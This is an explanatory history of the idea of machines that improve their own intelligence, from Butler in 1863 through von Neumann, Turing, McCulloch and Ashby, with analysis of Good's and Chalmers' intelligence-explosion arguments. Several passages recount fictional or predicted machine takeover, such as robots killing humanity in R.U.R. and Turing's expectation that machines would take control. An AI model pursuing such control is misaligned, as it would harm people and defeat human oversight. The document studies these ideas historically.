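# Ultraintelligent machines: the idea of machines that improve their own intelligence, before 1993

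## What the claim says, and how to read early versions of it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The idea predates the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler was already warning that people were building their own successors. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined these ideas in an essay on what he called the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unforeseeable.

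The idea is that people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines. That machine then builds another, or rebuilds itself, and the result is better still at this work. After enough repetitions of this cycle (the design loop), the machines are far beyond their first makers, who can no longer tell what will happen next.

### Four claims in one

That short story holds four separate claims:

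1. Surpassing: machines will exceed people in intellect.
2. Machine design: machines will design other machines or modify themselves.
3. Compounding: each improvement will make the next one easier or faster.
4. Unforeseeability: people cannot foresee what follows.

Any of these claims can hold while others fail, though many writers treat them as stages of one process. A chess program that beats every human player has surpassed people at one thing but designs nothing. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, have been writing machine code since the 1950s, but nobody thinks they have surpassed people in intelligence. Improvement can also compound without a machine designer, as when engineers use good computers to design better ones, then use those to design the next. *Models of Singularity* (2011), a survey of usage, lists self-improving technology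 and the intelligence explosion as different meanings of "singularity".

Under Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than people are. But the definition implies only this ability. How much better the next machine would be, and how long it would take to make, are empirical questions that the definition can't settle.

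The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that a system with much less general intelligence than people could in principle start the loop, provided it could make something significantly more intelligent than itself and its product could do the same. He adds that the clearest candidate for starting the loop is still the human race, which might do so by building the first machine more intelligent than people.

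Unforeseeability is the easiest of the four to assert. Fast change of any kind might cause it, and so might a single machine slightly cleverer than people, even if it never improved again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, illustrated the second route in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by arguing that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

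Yudkowsky sorted claims about the Singularity into three schools and found that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. The modest claims are that advances in technology speed up further advances, that minds smarter than ours would make the future strange, and that smarter minds could make still smarter ones. Someone who extends today's smooth curves of computing power to 2099 is predicting a world that is unpredictable according to the strong form of unforeseeability. He is also assuming that the pace will stay on the old curve after faster designers take over, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

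It helps to check which of the four claims each early author made, because they are easy to confuse. A timeline of early ideas by the LessWrong contributor lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, shows how much they vary. Butler in 1863 expected machines to surpass people and hold "the real supremacy over the world", but in the passage on the timeline, people keep giving the machines their powers. John von Neumann in 1949 described a critical size above which automata could produce automata more complex than themselves. This is a claim about machine design, with a hint of compounding, and there is no comparison with human intellect in the passage. Alan Turing in 1951 also made the surpassing claim. He thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, which does not require one machine to design another. Good in 1959 described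 a machine designing a better machine, with an "explosion" as the result. Julius Lukasiewicz in 1974 doubted that a merely intelligent man could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

### Why compounding carries the weight

Machines could surpass human intelligence and then stop improving, or they could keep designing new machines forever with little improvement. Either becomes a runaway only if the gains compound, and a little arithmetic shows how completely the outcome depends on this.

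Suppose the first machine's skill at design is 1, in some unit, and each round of redesign adds half as much as the round before: 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but ability never passes 3. If each machine is instead 1.5 times as able as its maker, then after ten rounds the newest machine is about 58 times as able as the first.

How long each round of improvement takes is a separate question. If every round takes two years, ten rounds take twenty years. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds four years, even with infinitely many rounds.

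| Rounds completed | Ability if gains halve | Ability if each machine is 1.5 times its maker | Years elapsed at two per round | Years elapsed if each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 7.6 | 10 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 2.998 | 57.7 | 20 | 3.996 |

In the early rows, after one round and after two, the series that later stalls is ahead of the series that runs away. So a machine that has improved itself once or twice, even impressively, is weak evidence of a coming explosion. Stronger evidence would have to show how the gains change from round to round.

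Either ability column can also be combined with either time column. If the times halve at each step in the series that never reaches 3, infinitely many machines arrive within four years, but none is three times as able as the first. More generally, Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster machines on an ever shorter cycle, and neither implies the other. He then combines the two. If a machine needs two years of its own working time to make a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and this can go on without limit, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years of calendar time. Chalmers grants that physics presumably forbids the infinity, but replies that the physical limits may be very far above human levels, so a process that only reached those limits would still be extraordinary.

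The 1.5 column can describe real machines only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial one in the argument. He gives three ways it might fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence. More intelligent systems may be no better at design. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If that last series continued forever, the total gain would be a little over 21 percent.

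Diminishing returns do not always put a ceiling on ability, though. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink every time, but their sum grows without limit. It grows very slowly, so ability reaches 10 only after 4,550 rounds. An author who shows that improvements never stop therefore still has to show that they amount to much, and a critic needs more than shrinking gains to show that they stop.

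There is some evidence on one link in the loop, the effect of better hardware on performance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This counts against inferring machine intelligence directly from hardware growth. It is less decisive about the design loop, because a cleverer designer might find better methods instead of using more transistors.

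It also depends on how intelligence is measured. On the usual chess rating scale, each equal gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in points is an exponential in odds. Chalmers sees the same difficulty in his own argument. If it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The logarithms of the 1.5 column, for example, rise in equal steps. He therefore allows only measures that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent", which is reasonable but leaves a good deal to judgement. He also offers a version without the word "intelligence", in which a particular capacity, such as programming, amplifies itself and other capacities increase with it, but someone then has to show that they do.

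The time columns also have a weakness, because a faster mind shortens only the thinking part of the work. If half of the first two-year round is design and half is construction, and only the design time halves with each round, the rounds take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, never less than one, and ten of them take twelve years. With each machine 1.5 times its maker, that is still rapid growth, but there are no longer infinitely many rounds before year four. The same consideration shapes current work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a software loop, a chip-technology loop and a chip-production loop, and gives the longest delays to chip production because it requires building new factories. Improvements might therefore keep compounding in software but stall in chip production.

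### Three kinds of machinery

What early authors could mean by a self-improving machine depended on the machines they knew or could imagine. Three terms provide most of the vocabulary needed to discuss the later cases.

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. On earlier machines, changing the task could mean moving cables or replacing parts. On a stored-program computer, it means writing different instructions into memory, which the machine can do itself. The first such computers ran in the late 1940s. A program could then do part of the work of machine design, by producing another program or changing its own instructions, without tools or new parts.

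A learning program changes its later behaviour based on its results. A simple one for a board game might score each position by adding up features (pieces ahead, control of the centre), each with a number attached, and adjust the numbers after wins and losses. It gets better at the game but usually not at learning, because the programmer's rule for adjusting the numbers stays fixed, and skill at the game doesn't help it write a better rule. Its self-improvement therefore doesn't compound, which is easy to miss in an excited account of a program that "taught itself".

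An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, loosely modeled on the brain. Each unit combines the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and sends out its own. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives useful answers, so what it has learned is stored across the connections rather than in a list of instructions that someone could read. Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain such a network, perhaps working closely with an ordinary computer that handled the more formal operations. He also assumed that teaching it by positive and negative reinforcement would resemble teaching a child.

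### Why 1993 is the dividing date

Vinge was using the word "Singularity" by January 1983, when the magazine *Omni* published a short opinion piece by him. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his nonfiction, gives that piece as his first attempt at the Singularity in print. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center on 30 and 31 March 1993, and a slightly changed version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, John Burden (2023) dates the spread of the term from this essay.

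Vinge's 1993 essay also contains all four claims. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He saw no reason why the resulting progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale, and he thought that existing models of the future would have to be discarded. Anyone writing after 1993 could find all four claims together in this one short text. Earlier authors had no such combined statement to adopt or reject, and modern readers who know it tend to read all four claims into earlier works that contain only some of them. 1993 is also a practical place to stop, and lukeprog ended his timeline there because interest in the subject grew afterward and new ideas began to arrive much faster.

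Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge used the same word, but he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

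## Machines that evolve and improve themselves, 1847 to 1945

Writers imagined machines that multiply before they imagined machines that improve. In 1833 the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler published a plan for a society without work, in which a few simple machines would make whatever people needed, including more machines. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, reports that Etzler based his calculations on a tenfold increase in the number of machines every year. At that rate one machine becomes 100,000 in five years. The machines would cast their copies from moulds, so they would multiply without getting better. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote in his novel *Coningsby* that the sight of machines making machines filled the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation".

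Neither man explained how such machines might get better. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how living things do. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and those better suited to their surroundings survive more often and pass on their differences. Over immense periods, these small changes add up. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of early writing on evolving machines, English thinkers soon connected Darwin's theory with the idea of machines making machines.

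### Samuel Butler's mechanical life

Samuel Butler went to New Zealand in 1859 and farmed sheep there. In December 1862 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published his dialogue explaining Darwin's theory. Darwin admired the dialogue enough to send it to a magazine editor in the hope of a reprint. On 13 June 1863 the *Press* published Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius".

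In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life, and later machines as their descendants. He describes the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that may one day drive clocks to extinction. He expects the growing power of self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for people. He predicts that people will live in comfortable servitude to machines, as horses and dogs do to people, and that the machines will treat them kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young.

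Butler first writes that the reproduction of machines will "remain always in our hands". But a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually grow reproductive organs of their own, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler gave a better account of how machines could reproduce. A traveller visits a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery, and he translates the book that explains why. The book argues that machines already have a reproductive system, because other machines systematically produce nearly all of them. To the objection that people make them do it, Butler replies that insects do the same for many plants, and nobody denies that those plants reproduce. Machines also don't have to copy themselves. A steam engine can't build another one, but a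 workshop full of machine tools and people can. Butler suggests that each class of machines will have its "special mechanical breeders", and that a complicated machine is a city or society of parts with many parents.

In this scheme, market competition takes the place of natural selection. If one manufacturer buys a better engine, his rivals have to buy one too, and the old type dies out. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* describes the process in *Erewhon* as a joint evolution of people and machines in which the machines behave as parasites. It quotes Butler as saying that they live off "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The imaginary author in *Erewhon* asks his readers to consider what a hundred thousand years of such progress will bring.

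In both the letter and the Erewhonian's argument, people breed the machines. Machines cut and forge the parts, but engineers have the ideas and customers choose among the results. No machine designs another, and Butler does not suggest that each improvement makes the next one easier. He claims that machines will surpass people, given a great deal of time, even without designing their own successors.

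Butler came closer to the idea of compounding improvement in an article that took the opposite side. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"), which the *Press* published in July 1865, calls it a mistake to treat machines as living rivals. Butler now argues that they are extra limbs, and that a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. With better limbs people could handle and perceive more, so their minds improved, and they went on to invent more limbs. He adds that the resulting change grows greater every century. This is an accelerating feedback loop, but it includes people, and only the poor, who can't afford the limbs, fall behind.

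### What Butler wanted done, and whether he meant it

Butler ends the 1863 letter by calling for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. He treats the objection that this is impossible as proof that his readers' servitude has already begun. The imaginary author in *Erewhon* is more careful. He would destroy the more advanced machines but admits that they are harmless in themselves, and he warns that suddenly ending steam power would bring anarchy because the population has grown to depend on it.

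An Ars Technica report of January 2025, which Slashdot reposted as *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, suggests that Butler's letter may be the first published argument for halting technology to prevent machine rule. The report adds that Butler later publicly embraced the letter's position. This is hard to reconcile with his writing in 1865, when he disowned the view of "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, and presented his new view as the product of a late glass of hot whisky and water. That year he also told Darwin that he had "assumed another character" in an earlier exchange in the *Press*, so he had a habit of writing in borrowed voices. *Erewhon* gives both sides, including a second writer who defends machines as limbs.

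Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler protested in the preface to the second edition that he would hate to laugh at Darwin. He hinted that his target was another book, one guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy", and told Darwin that he meant Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a work of theology from 1736. By his own account, the machine chapters are an example of bad reasoning. The literary scholar Herbert Sussman thinks Butler meant to be whimsical but may also have been seriously interested in the idea that living things are a kind of mechanism. Probably no single intention explains all three texts. The 1863 letter on its own is weak evidence that Butler feared machines, though readers could take up its argument whether or not he meant it.

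### Robots that cannot copy themselves

Early twentieth-century stories gave machines more independence, but at first not the ability to improve. In Frigyes Karinthy's Hungarian novel *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), Gulliver visits a planet of musical machines, where six or seven machines work together in a factory to assemble each new one. In the passage Taylor quotes, they manufacture "their equals".

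The robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", can't make another ordinary robot unaided, let alone a better one. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin describe the plot in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of their 2020 book. The robots are made of biochemical material and do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but people keep the formula for the essential living material in a safe. After a scientist gives some of the robots more human feelings, they revolt and kill almost everyone. The last people realise that the formula is the only thing they have to bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. lukeprog lists the play as an early story of robots destroying humanity.

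Machines that design other machines appeared in the 1920s in the pulps, which were cheap American fiction magazines. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain escapes from its inventor's laboratory and builds giants to attack the nearby towns. The brain gives the giants some intelligence but, as Taylor points out, takes care not to make them powerful enough to revolt. Hamilton had found a difficulty for any process in which each machine builds a separate successor, since a machine clever enough to design something cleverer than itself may also be clever enough to see the danger of doing so.

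Three years later S. Fowler Wright, a British writer, published "Automata" in *Weird Tales*. His machines outgrow their need for human servicing, reproduce, and design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Taylor and Dorin quote Wright's comparison of people in the early twentieth century with the first ape to draw branches together for shelter, who could not have foreseen a cathedral dome. The comparison is an early form of the claim that people cannot foresee what such machines will lead to.

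### Campbell's two stories

John W. Campbell, later one of the most influential science fiction editors, was 22 when he published *The Last Evolution* (1932), in which machines build better machines several times over. The story is set in 2538, when intelligent machines do all the necessary work for two million people, most of them idle. Invaders arrive with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines respond in three steps.

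1. The science-machines pool their knowledge and build a new thinking machine, F-1, in a day.
2. F-1 asks a human scientist, Roal, for his thoughts on the invaders' source of power. Roal muses about what keeps the electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom apart. F-1 works backwards from this idea to a smaller machine, F-2, and burns out its own generators in making it. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing ("my type is better") and takes it apart atom by atom.
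3. F-2 makes a machine to direct the others, and then takes up Roal's suggestion of a machine made of "pure, living force". It builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, which creates a mind without a material body. The first such mind attacks F-2, which destroys it. The second grows by its own effort and sends the invaders home.

F-2 is the important case because a machine designed it and it then designs something more able than itself, which forms a design loop. The loop is not purely mechanical, because at both decisive steps Roal has the idea and the machine works it out. The steps also don't get steadily faster. F-1 takes a day and F-2 apparently a few minutes, but the mind of pure force takes a day and a night. Roal says that machines change far faster than life does, but he is comparing machines with animals and doesn't say whether each improvement speeds up the next.

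The process also stops with the minds of force. F-2, who narrates the story some 125,000 years later, describes them as eternal and omniscient and mentions no successors, so Campbell seems to have meant the "last" in his title literally.

Unlike the earlier story, "The Machine", which Campbell published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, describes a machine that improves itself without hints from human scientists. The people of a distant planet build several thinking machines and give them scientific problems to work on. One machine is given the problem of how to make a better thinking machine, and it "advanced slowly, and as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly".

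Campbell barely explains why the machines' work should speed up. He mentions that they think constantly and forget nothing they want to remember, which would make them good at the work from the first day but doesn't explain why it should go faster later. Diminishing returns could still slow down a machine that never rests. The story then turns to a subject closer to Butler's. The machine supplies everyone's needs, people begin to treat it as a god and lose the ability to look after themselves, and it leaves for their own good.

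### Which came first

The table sets these works against the four claims.

| Work | Machines surpass people | Machines design machines | Each improvement speeds the next | People cannot foresee the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 letter and the Erewhonian's argument | Yes, over ages | No, people design them | No | No, he is sure of the outcome |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | In power | No | No | No |
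| Wright, "Automata" | Yes | Yes | Technology in general speeds up | Yes |
| Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | Yes | Yes, with human hints | No | No, Roal foresees the final machine |
| Campbell, "The Machine" | Yes | Yes, it redesigns itself | Yes | Not in the account of its origin |

"Automata" (1929) has the first clear design loop of these works if machines need only design their own offspring. But Taylor and Dorin don't describe the offspring in that story as better designers than their parents, which a stricter definition requires. *The Last Evolution* (1932) does show this. "The Machine", published thirty years before Good's paper, is the first of these works in which improvement feeds on itself.

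Any such ranking is provisional. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* states that its literature search was mainly in English. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin named "Automata" as the earliest pulp story they had found about machines that reproduce and design themselves. By 2024, Taylor had found Hamilton's story, which was published three years before "Automata" and hints at the same idea.

Butler's idea persisted alongside Campbell's. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another world laugh at people for thinking themselves the masters: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the robots outlive humanity, try to build more of their kind, and fail. Taylor and Dorin describe other stories up to 1945, but none takes the self-improvement loop further than Campbell did.

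### Influence and resemblance

Butler's influence is the best documented. E. M. Forster acknowledged it, and his story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who depend entirely on a worldwide machine, which fails when its own repair system breaks down. In 1935, for the centenary of Butler's birth, a New Zealand newspaper ran an article headed *A Prophet Among the Machines*. Among scientists the clearest case is Turing, who named *Erewhon* when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

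Other connections are only resemblances. Taylor compares Etzler's moulds with the stored instructions in von Neumann's later design for a self-reproducing machine, but he calls the analogy partial and doesn't suggest that von Neumann had read Etzler. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that space colonies might each build "a new and better globe" inside the old one. Taylor and Dorin find his view of people and machines close to the one in Butler's 1865 article, but this agreement doesn't show that Bernal learned from Butler.

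lukeprog concluded from his timeline that such ideas developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". That may be so, but a list of similar ideas in order of date can't show it, because two writers who both watch machines improve may reach the same thought separately. For Campbell the evidence is thinner than for Butler. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made the point about machines designing better machines outside science fiction, so he knew that the idea was in the stories, but the remark doesn't establish that he had read Campbell's.

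## Von Neumann, Turing and the cyberneticians, 1946 to 1958

Campbell's stories don't address an obvious objection to machines that build better machines. To build something, a machine needs a complete plan of it and the equipment to read the plan and carry it out. The maker therefore seems to contain everything in its product and more, so the product must be simpler. If that is right, each generation of machines will be cruder than the one before, and the design loop can't start.

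The mathematician John von Neumann stated this objection in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture to the Hixon Symposium. He pointed out that organisms break the supposed rule by having offspring as complex as themselves, and that complexity has even increased through evolution. So the reasoning had to contain a mistake. Von Neumann looked for it by working out, on paper, how an automaton (roughly, a machine that runs by fixed rules) could copy itself.

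### A machine that builds from a description

Von Neumann took the central idea from Alan Turing, who about twelve years earlier had described a universal computing machine. Turing's machines read and write marks on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that one of these machines, the universal machine, can do everything that a machine of twice its size and complexity can do. Someone writes the other machine's table on the tape, and the universal machine looks up each rule and follows it. Von Neumann thought this no more mysterious than using a dictionary and a grammar.

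Turing's machines produce only marks on tape, whereas von Neumann needed machines that produce machines. He imagined a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen elementary kinds, and an automaton with three working units:

- A constructor, A, takes a description of any automaton and builds that automaton from the floating parts.
- A copier, B, takes a description and makes a second one exactly like it, as an office machine duplicates punched tape.
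- A controller, C, sets the other two to work in the right order.

Von Neumann called the three units together D. He then wrote a description of D, in a form built from the same elementary parts, and put it inside D. The result, E, reproduces in three steps:

1. C has A follow the description, and A builds a new D with no description inside it.
2. C has B copy the description.
3. C puts the copy into the new D, which is now a complete E, and cuts it loose.

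A stays the same size whatever it builds, and reads a longer description when the product is larger. The original objection therefore fails, because it assumed that a maker must contain the plan and so be bigger than its product.

Von Neumann avoided another apparent problem by describing only D. A description of E would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. E uses the description of D twice, once when A follows it as a set of instructions and once when B copies it without interpreting it. D is complete before its description exists, and inserting the description does not change D.

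If the description covers D and some further device, F, the automaton will reproduce itself and also make an F. Since B copies the whole description, later generations can make F too. If an accident alters the part of the description that deals with F, the line goes on reproducing but makes a different device. An accident in the part that deals with D will usually wreck the machinery of reproduction and end the line. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the change in F to a non-lethal mutation, though he warned that real genes probably hold general cues rather than complete descriptions.

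*From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, credits von Neumann almost alone with the theory of self-reproducing machines in this period. It also finds in his work the first suggestion that such a machine could be a general-purpose manufacturer, since F can be anything that someone can describe.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that the objection is probably right about simple automata, which can make only things simpler than themselves, but that automata above a certain minimum level of complexity can reproduce or even "construct higher entities". He didn't say what that minimum is. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1952) passed on two colleagues' estimate that specifying such an automaton takes about as much information as a full-sized protein molecule can carry. If they were right, the minimum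 is far below the complexity of anything that thinks.

In 1949 von Neumann returned to the subject in five lectures at the University of Illinois. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, he wanted to find the point beyond which machines reproduce without outside control while possibly growing more complex. lukeprog quotes him as saying in the lectures that, above a critical size, the building of automata by automata, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and each automaton will produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

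lukeprog thinks this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It does have the same shape, a chain in which each machine makes a better one, and "higher potentialities" suggests something more than extra parts. But the scheme doesn't explain where the better descriptions come from. A will build whatever someone describes to it, and B will copy the description, but no part of the automaton writes a new one. In the 1948 lecture a description changes only when a person replaces it or an accident alters it. Accidents followed by selection can produce remarkable things, as evolution has, but they are slow and most of them do damage. Von Neumann had removed an obstacle to machines *building* more complex machines, and left the designing to somebody else.

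A more complex machine isn't necessarily more intelligent either. If F is a clock, and later changes to the description add a second clock and then a third, each new machine is more complex than the last but no more intelligent. Von Neumann admitted that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of "complication", so his threshold can't measure anything as specific as skill at design.

Earlier in the 1948 lecture, von Neumann gave a reason to think that describing an intelligent machine would be the hard part. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that anyone could write such a description of thinking. A list of everything that people recognise as a triangle would be very long, though perhaps possible. An account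 of visual analogy in general might need thousands of volumes, or an impractical number, and the simplest description of it might be the wiring of the visual brain. In the discussion afterwards, he said he suspected that a network designed from the outward behaviour of the nervous system would be much larger than the real one, possibly too large to fit into the physical universe.

The discussion also turned to errors, which matter to any line of machines that must avoid degenerating. Von Neumann considered a machine that makes one mistake in 10 billion operations, and so would make about 100 mistakes in a problem of a trillion operations. He then imagined linking three such machines, which would compare results after every operation and accept the majority result. The chance that two of them would err on the same operation at any point in the problem is about one in 33 million. This arithmetic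 assumes that the machines fail independently. Three machines with the same design fault would agree on the same wrong answer, and a machine that designs its successors could introduce such a fault.

### Turing's learning machines

Turing expected machines to learn, so his approach did not require anyone to write out a complete description of intelligence. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (about 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk.

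Turing's machine would keep an indexed record of its experiences. When it had to choose, it would look up similar past situations and base its choice on what it had done then and how that had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would educate it, using one signal for pleasure and another for pain. Turing also wanted a random element, so that the machine's behavior would not depend on experience alone.

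Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. A machine could go on learning for two centuries and pass on what it knew to other machines, whereas a person dies after decades of learning and the next person has to start again.

Turing's argument that machines would quickly overtake people doesn't depend on machines designing better machines, because the ones that take control could be the same ones that people first switched on. Long life and conversation add to what the machines know, but Turing didn't claim that each addition makes the next one come faster. He came closest to that claim when he suggested that a machine might devise new indexes from patterns in its old ones, which would make it better at learning as well as better informed,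 but he didn't base his prediction on this.

Turing's reasons also don't fully support his conclusion that machines would soon overtake people. They explain why machines would keep improving after a human being had stopped, but an immortal machine could still learn slowly. He needed an estimate of how fast machines learn compared with people, and in 1951 nobody had one. I. J. Good, who had worked with him during the war, later gave a different reason to expect machines to overtake people quickly.

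### McCulloch joins learning to building

Von Neumann's automaton could build other machines and Turing's machine could learn, but neither could do both. McCulloch combined the two abilities in a single sentence of the paper he read in New York in September 1952.

Most of the paper is about machines that learn games. McCulloch imagined a machine that wants to play chess and to win but has no rules in its program. Its opponent stops playing whenever the machine makes an illegal move, and the machine gradually infers the rules from this. Its first moves are almost random. Failure disrupts its internal state and success leaves it unchanged, a principle McCulloch took from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. A machine with the rules built in would have an easier start, but the learning machine could go on to learn checkers or Go. McCulloch cited an estimate that the learning machine would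 need to store about ten trillion bits, but that its circuits would otherwise be no more complicated than those of some existing computers.

Near the end he summarised von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton and added that, because such a machine can learn, the ones it builds could be "better adapted to its environment". The machine could use what it learns to improve the descriptions from which it builds its successors.

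McCulloch left out a step, however. A machine stores what it learns in its memory, but B copies the description that the machine started with. Unless the machine rewrites that description to include what it has learned, its offspring will start without that knowledge. McCulloch did hint at how the rewriting might work. He noted that the computers of his day usually took their programs from a separate tape and could not alter them, whereas Turing's universal machine keeps orders and data on one tape. Like a stored-program computer, Turing's machine could in principle edit its own plans.

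"Better adapted" is also a weaker claim than "more intelligent". In an undemanding environment, the best-adapted machine might be one that had fewer circuits and needed fewer resources to run. McCulloch did not say that the better-adapted machines would be better at making machines, as they would have to be for the improvements to compound. He applied the idea to the past, suggesting that people themselves are the product of an evolution of robots that began in the primordial slime.

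### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby faced a version of the old objection that concerned intellect rather than complexity, which held that a machine can select only what its designer has made it select, so it can do no more than the designer can. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he replied that medieval engineers could have said the same about strength, since no system of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel, he wrote, can keep a whole factory running, because his effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

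Time's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a report for general readers, explained the proposal with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. Ashby's own, bolder comparison was with a workman who controls a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times the power of his muscles. An amplifier of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. That number doesn't mean much, because IQ places a person relative to other people rather than measuring an amount of something. The serious part of the paper is Ashby's account of what there is to amplify.

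Ashby held that intelligence, for his purposes, is the power of appropriate selection. Producing answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, as they turn left or right after collisions, produce that sequence of digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air produces false equations just as readily, and a mathematician differs from it in rejecting them.

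Selection can happen in two stages, as with the stoker. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then picks out the stones. Ashby measured the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he knows two plumbers and decides to call Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The additional selecting power comes from the directory, which other people compiled, just as the stoker's additional power comes from the coal. So the designer of a selection amplifier has to find a source of selecting power, because the amplifier can't create it from nothing.

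Ashby proposed to find solutions by making random changes and testing the results. Suppose a government wants fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The designer connects the economy to a device that keeps disturbing it with random changes until all these conditions hold. The combined system can settle only in a state that meets the conditions, and the designer doesn't need to know that state in advance.

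Ashby had a working example, the Homeostat, which consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another and moved four needles. Whenever the needles could not stay at the centre, the machine tried new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until it found one that kept them stable. Nobody had worked out in advance which combination would work. This showed that the principle works for four needles, a far simpler system than an economy.

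Ashby spent almost half the paper on an obvious difficulty, time. He first estimated that searching two moves ahead for each side in chess, with ten men a side and six squares open to each man, would take nearly a billion billion years at a million positions a second. But he apparently multiplied as though all ten men moved at once. A player moves only one man per turn, which gives about 60 choices. Four turns then give about 13 million sequences, which would take 13 seconds to search at the same speed.

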